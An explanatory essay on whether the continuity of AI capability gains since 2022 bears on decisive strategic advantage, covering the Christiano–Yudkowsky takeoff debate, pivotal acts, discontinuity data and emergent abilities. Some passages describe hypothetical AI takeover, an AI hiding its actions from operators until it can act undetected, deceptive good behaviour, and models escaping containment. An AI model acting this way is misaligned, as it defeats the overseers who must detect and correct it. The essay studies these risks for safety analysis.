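# Continuity of AI Capability Gains Since 2022 as Evidence About Decisive Strategic Advantage

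## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why does smooth progress matter to it?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to prevent everyone else from catching up or resisting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about what might happen once machines think much better than people do. Some people expect advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump that gives one developer, or one AI system, this kind of advantage. Others expect steady gains spread among several developers, with time to react. AI has improved quickly and largely in public view since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so there is now a record to compare with both expectations. Even if that record shows smooth progress, it takes several steps to conclude from it that nobody will take over.

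Bostrom's original definition of a decisive strategic advantage, quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), requires advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". The holder must have this ability but might never use it. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the holder's rivals at the time. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a ruler may have to be safe from every attack that others could mount, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely.

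A country would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, which now stop one great power from giving orders to another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a worry that AI could locate and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through. A country with both capabilities could order its rivals to close their AI laboratories, and they would have to comply because they could no longer threaten anyone with the warheads they still had.

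A company could be in the same position if it, rather than its government, controlled the systems. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), take seriously the possibility that one country, company or person ends up with nearly all power, and mention automated armies loyal to whoever runs them. If nobody controls the AI, the AI itself holds the advantage. Bostrom's framework allows for this. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, describes the framework as a contest in which people, governments and computers are all possible contenders.

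### Some vocabulary

Most of the systems at issue today are language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The developer then trains it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The model's abilities come from training rather than being programmed by hand, so even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do.

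Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce a model. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. So far, models have improved fairly regularly with more compute, which is one reason people expect smooth progress.

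A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, which lets researchers compare models from different years. On MMLU, a benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. Once every strong model scores near the top, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Test questions also end up in training text, which inflates the scores.

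The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The public frontier includes only released models, so it differs from the frontier whenever a company has a stronger model that it hasn't released.

### Two plans

People who disagree about decisive advantage tend to favor different plans for making AI safe. If one actor will pull far ahead, there is only one first AI capable enough to decide the outcome, and if it pursues the wrong goals, nobody will have the power to correct it. If its makers can steer it, they will temporarily have a power that no one else has, while less careful groups work on the same thing. They will be tempted to use that power before they lose it, and doing so may look necessary.

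Using a decisive strategic advantage is called a pivotal act. LessWrong hosts a broad definition of the term by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as an act that decisively settles a win for humanity or drastically raises the odds of one. Moving the odds from 50% to 51% would not qualify. In arguments about strategy, the term usually refers more narrowly to one drastic action by which the first actor with a powerful, controllable AI stops others from building a dangerous one. The usual example, which the wiki page *Pivotal act* traces to a dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, is having the AI build self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. In a gentler example from Yudkowsky's own list, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster than life. Each of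 them would get about 27 years to work on AI safety per calendar day, which would give them far more time to think than their rivals but would not directly stop any rival.

If power stays spread out, gradual strengthening looks feasible instead, with people using each generation of AI to improve safety research, defences and institutions before the next arrives. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out such a plan in detail. The paper expects general capability to grow fairly smoothly, so it proposes preparing for foreseeable abilities rather than for an arbitrarily powerful system. For instance, developers would harden the sealed environments that contain models before any model is able to copy itself out of one. The plan can handle surprises that are not too large, frequent or general, but it would fail if all capabilities made one big leap together.

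The two camps agree on more than this suggests. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that alignment (making an AI's goals match its makers' intentions) has to work on the first "critical" try. He rejects the further claim that researchers can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that try. Smooth progress matters here because it gives researchers those earlier tries.

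The dispute also matters for governments and for law. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a finish line, which is why countries don't race over GDP, and that a decisive advantage is the only plausible finish line in AI. Without one, a country that comes second can catch up later, which weakens the case for cutting corners on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that if a single company can leap years ahead, liability and market pressure may do little because they act after the harm, and rules already in force would work better.

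### From "no jumps" to "no takeover"

One argument holds that smooth progress makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely. On this view, if gains come without jumps, followers stay close enough to the leader to resist whatever it attempts, alone or in a coalition, and the world sees danger coming. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo met versions of this argument often enough to write a reply, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). The argument's usual model was the Industrial Revolution, in which growth was continuous, trade and theft spread the new techniques, and no single country ended up ruling the rest.

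Each step makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and it is easy to construct cases in which one step fails even if the others hold.

A sudden jump in capability need not put one developer further ahead of the others. Suppose an outsider discovers a way of prompting existing models that makes all of them far better overnight, and posts it online. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats this as a real hazard, because users would suddenly have abilities that no one had tested for safety. But every developer would gain at once, so the gaps between them would stay the same. Unless the new ability is itself the dangerous one, the world would also still have warning before that one arrives.

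Smooth growth also doesn't prevent one developer from pulling far ahead. If two developers start level and one improves fourfold a year while the other improves threefold, both progress smoothly, but the leader is about 4 times ahead after five years and almost 18 times ahead after ten. Everyone can see the gap growing. On Kokotajlo's account, a leader might get such an edge by keeping its own discoveries secret while using the ones everyone else publishes.

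A follower close behind the leader may still be unable to resist it. Kokotajlo, who admits to being no historian, claims that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that those steamships were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. A navy one shipbuilding generation behind was close by peacetime standards and had seen the new ships coming, but it would still have lost. The example is rough, since one could call the first ironclad a jump, but it shows that a follower's safe distance depends on how quickly weapons become obsolete.

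Steady progress does not guarantee that outsiders will see danger coming. Suppose two companies are about equally advanced and improving steadily, and neither could overpower the other. Each keeps its best models in-house to speed up its own research. Sarma and colleagues note that in a situation like this, outsiders would see little of the gains until the companies decided to deploy. Governments that track released models would find out late.

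The argument is also limited, even if every step holds, because it concerns rivals checking one another, and people could lose control to AI without any one party winning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith draws a comparison with chimpanzees, which are powerless even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Humans could end up in the same position if many AI systems of similar strength competed with one another.

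*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point about safeguards by comparing the capability of AI, *C*<sub>AI</sub>, with the human capacity to control it, *C*<sub>control</sub>, on a common scale. The gap between them, *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, grows whenever d*C*<sub>AI</sub>/d*t* is greater than d*C*<sub>control</sub>/d*t*, even if both curves are perfectly smooth. The inequality alone doesn't show that the gap is large or that control is failing. Showing either also requires knowing the starting gap and how long the difference in rates lasts.

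### Continuity, speed, lead and conversion

Much of the confusion comes from treating four quantities as one. For example, in a comment in Katja Grace's reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano wrote that the chance of a decisive advantage seemed to come down to a "rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities". That phrase combines speed ("rapid") with discontinuity ("unexpected jump"). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* distinguishes the two in its discussion of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff can be fast and still follow earlier trends, with no actor far ahead of the others.

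Progress is continuous if gains arrive when expected from the earlier trend, which can be plotted against inputs or time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes smooth progress relative to inputs, meaning compute, data and research effort, but explicitly does not assume it relative to calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, effort rises sharply, and progress that is smooth relative to effort can be abrupt over time. DeepMind's researchers reply that AI would by then be doing much of the safety work too, so preparation would speed up along with the danger. That holds only if developers assign enough of the new labour to safety.

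Speed is the amount gained per year, and a perfectly regular trend can be extremely fast. The same document cites growth in training compute of about fourfold a year. Mobile phone adoption grew twofold a year at its peak in the 1980s, and solar installation grew 1.5-fold a year in the 2000s. At fourfold a year, training compute grows about a thousandfold in five years without departing from the trend.

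The size of a lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The faster capability grows, the larger the gap a given lead represents. If capability grows fourfold a year, a six-month lead is a twofold gap, and if it grows sixteenfold, the same lead is a fourfold gap. A developer's lead can therefore stay constant in months while its practical value rises, which is how a short lead might become decisive without any jump in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think of capability as a series of levels, no single one of which confers a decisive advantage. A developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

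Conversion, the turning of capability into power, is the hardest of the four to observe, and benchmark scores provide almost no evidence about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe to suggest that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, such as drones. Those weapons must be manufactured, and robotics has progressed slowly. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the test is whether AI could undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

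The atomic bomb is the closest historical test of a decisive strategic advantage, and people disagree about what it shows. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. One member of Grace's reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world in those years by striking early. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

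Conversion can also favour a leader whose models are no longer better than anyone else's. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a modelling study, makes this argument using DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model seemed in January 2025 to match leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. That kind of efficiency closes a gap in capability, but it does not provide data centres or put the models to use across an economy.

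## What did each side of the argument predict before the evidence came in?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about how fast AI would advance, an exchange Scott Alexander described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry did, through many inventions over decades. Ten years after that debate, Christiano also argued for gradual progress, but his case allows for much faster change than Hanson's. He and Yudkowsky were still arguing in mid-2022, so both made predictions before most of the evidence came in.

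### The gradualist case

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output was growing by 3–4% a year when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, and at that rate it doubles about every twenty years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, compares Christiano's criterion with Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom.

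The case rests on two premises, which Christiano states in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018): a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. So the worse version comes first, and the world is already very different by the time anyone has the full version. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

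Investors have a reason to fund a weaker AI before a stronger one is possible. If someone can raise a sum *X* to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising *X*/2 to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, and collecting six months of enormous profits. Christiano applies the same reasoning to military force, arguing that a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a large but not decisive advantage and used it to seize what the leader had. This military case is where gradual progress bears most directly on decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky objects that the argument assumes everyone can get their strongest AI to do what they want.

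Competition also makes it rare for a single project to make a giant gain alone, because where many well-funded teams are looking for improvements, they have already found the easy ones. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, looks like a counterexample. Christiano argued that Go programs improved abruptly because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He didn't expect anything similar in an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

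He treats self-improvement the same way. At some point AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. Progress would soon be extremely fast. But a system that could improve itself explosively in a day would arrive years after one that could do so in a month, so the weaker system would already have improved itself explosively.

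### The case for a late threshold

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. He infers that a small change in a mind's design can bring many abilities at once, and that AI developers could hit on such a change too.

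Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Traits under selection change gradually, while other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. Developers will work on usefulness at every stage, so it should rise steadily. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and he thinks it would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. Yudkowsky accepts that developers and evolution select for different things, but he thinks this shows only that AI could take a smoother path, whereas the human case shows that an abrupt path exists. Both points seem partly right, so the analogy does little to settle the disagreement.

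Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, an argument that doesn't depend on biology. If each neutron leads on average to *k* further neutrons, a population of *N* neutrons becomes *N* × *k*<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, the population shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size if *k* is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. A difference of 0.2% in *k* can therefore decide whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If AI research done by AI behaves like this, mediocre self-improvement might come only a month or an hour before the explosive kind.

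Christiano accepts that AI could speed up its own improvement in a runaway loop, but he expects it to overtake human researchers when it works about as fast as they do, rather than only once it can double its ability in ten seconds. Progress at that point would still be near its earlier pace. In the nuclear comparison, the reaction grows once *k* passes 1, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each generation lasts.

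An AI's behaviour can change abruptly even if its abilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything.

He also doubted that economic statistics would give any warning. He said that designing a vaccine could already take as little as a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so somewhat cleverer AI wouldn't help much. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He didn't expect the decisive system to come from the most crowded part of the field, either. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were both odd prototypes that received a small share of the money spent on transport or weapons. He thought somebody might spend $1 billion on the crucial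 approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky set out what this would mean for safety. Developers can learn from weak systems, but many of the dangerous problems will not appear in them. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem is about average in its order of appearance, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will show up only after it does. A system strong enough to kill everyone gives its makers no second try. They can't simply wait, either, because he expects five other groups to have the same destructive capability within two years of the leader. That is why he thinks the leader needs a pivotal act. The leader in this story is only months or a couple of years ahead, and what makes the lead decisive is the threshold it has just crossed. (Kokotajlo had argued in 2019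 that a short lead might suffice even in a gradual takeoff.)

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this moment the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Systems start to work very well in areas far from their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. Soares predicts that their abilities will carry over to these areas but their alignment will not. For instance, developers might train a model to be honest by checking its answers. In a field where nobody can check its answers, the model could still reason well but might stop being honest, if its honesty depended on the checking. In July 2022 Soares added that the turn would probably break many of a system's existing alignment properties, and that existing research mostly neglected this problem.

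### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and he agrees with much of it. He writes that AI could take power in an abrupt coup, and that there are probably no strong technical obstacles to AI progress around human level. Once AI has a large impact on the world, he expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months.

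He expects AI to improve itself by doing research and development much as people do, and to get gradually better at it rather than cross a threshold where it becomes "smart enough". Like DeepMind's researchers after him, he expects AI to speed up safety work along with other research, though he admits that this doesn't guarantee success.

He also doubts that a powerful AI would keep its best abilities hidden. Training rewards impressive work, so it weeds out systems that hold back, and people should see slightly less impressive feats before molecular nanotechnology. This argument applies only to abilities that developers try to draw out. If nobody asks a model to find weaknesses in its own containment, training doesn't push it to reveal that it can.

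On whether alignment carries over to more intelligent systems, Christiano points out that developers can keep training a system as it becomes more intelligent, rather than training it only once at a safe level. He finds animal breeding a better comparison than natural selection. If people bred humans for friendliness, with the smartest of the friendly ones in charge, he thinks it would quite likely work throughout the present human range and would plausibly break down only far above it. He says he states most of these disagreements without argument, so his reply is more useful as a list of what he expected than as a refutation.

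### What each view predicted

The table shows what the two men expected in the years before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubles over four years before it doubles in one; a year of 10% growth is very likely before any catastrophe | Stays on trend until the world ends abruptly; 10% growth from AI is possible but would favour Christiano |
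| Spending | Reaches trillions of dollars, covering all the relevant technologies | May become very large, while the decisive system comes from a neglected approach |
| Coding assistants | Start below $10 million a year in value, then perhaps double every year | Could stagnate for five years or leap within two |
| Skill compared with people | Moves slowly through the human range on many tasks | Can pass the human range very quickly, as in Go |
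| AI research | AI automates it gradually | Full automation probably comes only after the threshold |
| Safety problems | Many appear early enough to study | Many first appear in systems that are already dangerous |

Christiano's column mostly contains things he says will happen, while Yudkowsky's mostly contains things he says could happen, which frustrated Christiano. Yudkowsky kept saying that events such as AlphaGo had surprised gradualists, and Christiano thought that anyone who says so should be willing to predict what comes next. By the end of the 2021 chat, Christiano had concluded that the two views differed on few predictions that anyone could check in advance. Yudkowsky's firmest claims were about what happens after the threshold, and he expected the world to end soon after it.

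In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), one of their conversations, Yudkowsky wrote that a new result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to the frontier of AI. The result was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky added that he was having trouble working out how much play MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed.

Christiano offered a market test of his belief that competition shrinks leads. He predicted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would lose its roughly tenfold markup and do worse than other companies exposed to AI. He had lost a similar bet the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%.

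### How much can a smooth record tell?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Someone's odds after seeing the evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to "smooth throughout" and "smooth until a late threshold". The forecaster thinks four years without a large jump have a 90% chance under the first hypothesis and a 75% chance under the second, if the threshold is still to come. If four years then pass without a large jump, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, and belief in "smooth throughout" rises from 50% to only about 55%. The change is small because that outcome was likely under both hypotheses.

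The same four years would be much stronger evidence against someone who expected frequent jumps. If a smooth record had only a 20% chance on that view, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5, and equal odds would become 82% to 18% in favor of the smooth view. A large jump would also have changed the original forecaster's beliefs more than its absence did. It had a 10% chance on the smooth view and a 25% chance on the threshold view, so it would have raised belief in the threshold view from 50% to about 71%.

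These percentages are invented, and the result depends a good deal on the 75%. Yudkowsky never gave such a number, but he did say he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding model, either stagnated or took a massive leap. Someone who spreads probability that widely must assign less of it to steady growth, so steady growth counts somewhat against their view. If the 75% were 50%, the ratio would be 1.8 and belief in "smooth throughout" would rise to 64%. A smooth record is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that almost anything could happen than against a late threshold.

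If ten benchmarks all rise steadily because developers keep adding compute, they are close to being one observation. Multiplying their likelihood ratios together, as if they were independent, would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their forecasts differed, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems, and solving four or five is usually enough for gold. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that in November 2021 he put the probability below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

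Christiano had started lower. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He raised his estimate for gold after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs, because several problems might happen to suit machines in a lucky year. He thought a bronze or silver medal was much more likely, at perhaps 20%, and said in advance that neither would count in Yudkowsky's favor. The terms weren't perfectly clear, as Christiano noted in the comments on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was about systems built before that summer's contest.

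In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* pointed out that they solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Students get nine hours in total. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported gold-level results at that year's contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. Each company's system solved five of the six problems and missed the last and hardest one. Christiano had written beforehand that gold without the hardest problems would change his mind in the same direction, but by less.

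Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio was 2, or one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is an eighth of a bit. Christiano at first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's opinions twice the weight. He stopped recommending this after a commenter called it far too strong, since neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

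Before the result, Christiano also said how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3, so he considered the result relevant to takeoff. He reasoned that a win would suggest that progress depends more on how much engineering effort people choose to make than on slow scaling.

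But he did not think a win would reveal much about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Without an earlier trend, nobody can tell how many years of progress the gold medal represents, and therefore whether it was a discontinuity. The medal did show that AI was improving at mathematics faster than Christiano had expected. It also followed some visible intermediate steps. By April 2024 AI could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, against an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists, and the silver-level result came that summer. A gradualist who expected faster progress could have given gold a 50% chance without believing in any threshold.

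## What counts as a sudden jump in AI capability?

A result is a jump only in comparison with an earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the size of a jump in years, by working out how much later the old trend would have produced the same result. If *y* is the level reached, *t* the date and *r* the earlier yearly rate of progress, the size is

*D* = (*y*<sub>new</sub> − *y*<sub>last</sub>)/*r* − (*t*<sub>new</sub> − *t*<sub>last</sub>)

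In AI Impacts' example, a technology was at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The trend predicted 610, so the excess is 190 units, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the level. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* notes that if nothing happens for a century and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the size of the discontinuity, *D*, is zero. Similarly, a company that held back its models for a year and then released one exactly on trend would surprise its customers without causing a discontinuity.

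AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress and large if it equals at least 100. It examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. For many of the jumps, earlier records were too sparse or uneven to support a reliable forecast. AI Impacts therefore also judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clear departures from a well-established trend. Ten events produced a large, robust jump, among them the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb.

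Such jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. AI Impacts chose trends that somebody suspected of jumping, so this isn't the rate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* points out that the candidates had already survived earlier rounds of selection. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump of even ten years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ratings of chess programs as so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was very short.

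The atomic bomb is the most frequently cited case, and the size of its jump depends on what one measures. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. The bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* converts to some 7,000 years of progress. There was no clear jump in power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, excluding the Manhattan Project's factories and research, while TNT cost about $10,500 per ton. The figures are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

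AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they have searched hard for small improvements. This is close to Christiano's argument about competition. But while the cost of explosive power showed nothing unusual in 1945, power per kilogram jumped. That mattered because a bomber can lift only so much weight, so power per kilogram determined how much damage one aircraft could do to a city.

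AI Impacts also doubts that the chain reaction explains the size of the jump, which it attributes to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI to a nuclear pile depends on the chain reaction. If AI Impacts is right, the lesson for AI would be to look for a new source of capability far richer than the old one, as well as for a self-reinforcing process.

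### Level shifts, slope changes and acceleration

Progress can run ahead of an old trend without a jump. The invented series below all start out gaining 10 points a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
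| Steady acceleration | 100 | 110 | 122 | 136 | 152 | 170 | 190 |

With the level shift, the technology gains 20 extra points in year 3 and then returns to its old pace, so it stays two years ahead of the old trend. With the slope change, the pace doubles after year 2. No single year stands out, but by year 6 the technology is four years ahead and its lead is still growing. With steady acceleration, each year's gain is 2 points larger than the last, and nobody could identify a date when the trend changed.

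Measuring more often helps distinguish a level shift from a slope change. On yearly data, the formula gives a jump of one year for the slope change in the table, because two years of progress arrived in one. On monthly data, it gives a jump of one month. For the level shift, it gives a jump of two years on both yearly and monthly data.

Grace found that jumps and changes of pace often come together. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. In 1987, for example, a new superconductor worked at a temperature about 140 years ahead of the trend, and the pace of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The printing press seems to have mainly changed the pace. The doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. If Grace's pattern holds,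 progress in AI may not return to its old pace after a jump.

The shapes of capability growth are hard to tell apart while they are happening. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later data. On any one measure that sped up, several upward-bending curves did about equally well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues tried a simpler detection method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed. Even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 in favour of acceleration.

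### How the scale can create or hide a jump

The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. Suppose a technology doubles every year, going 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The first four points rise by an average of 2.33 a year, so someone who expects straight-line growth would score the step from 8 to 16 as a jump of 2.4 years. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is exactly on trend. The choice of trend makes a large difference for the *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. If ships had been growing by a steady percentage, it was some 400 years ahead of its time. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, Grace finds a jump of only 11 to 13 years.

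A threshold can also turn smooth progress into a jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress in crossing speed at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the record until they could fly 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the liners if it had had enough range. Grace thinks people watching the speed and range of rockets could have foreseen the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

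Tasks with many steps have the same effect in AI. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is *p*<sup>20</sup>.

| Accuracy per step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

When a task requires 20 independent steps to all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 81% adds about a third of a percentage point to the success rate for the whole task, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15 points. A researcher who records only finished tasks would therefore see years of failure and then a sudden breakthrough, although scoring each step would show steady progress. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than this calculation implies.

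The steady curve is better for forecasting, but the steep one may better reflect real-world consequences. An attacker who needs all 20 steps to break into a bank gains little from a model that manages 17. If the model's success rate per step rose from 90% to 99%, the attacker's chance of completing all 20 could rise from about one in eight to four in five. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of threshold, although someone who measured the steps could see it approaching.

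### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about jumps in language models began in 2022 and was partly about this kind of scoring. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic such as three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in training compute, until the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute.

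If abilities can appear like this, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. That would be a problem for a plan like DeepMind's, which relies on preparing for foreseeable abilities.

Wei and his colleagues already saw that scoring might explain part of the effect, because many tests gave no credit for an answer that was nearly right. For six of the tasks, they computed the cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Among small models, the loss fell as size increased, even while scores stayed flat. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, though, because scores also rose sharply on some multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers in which small errors could add up.

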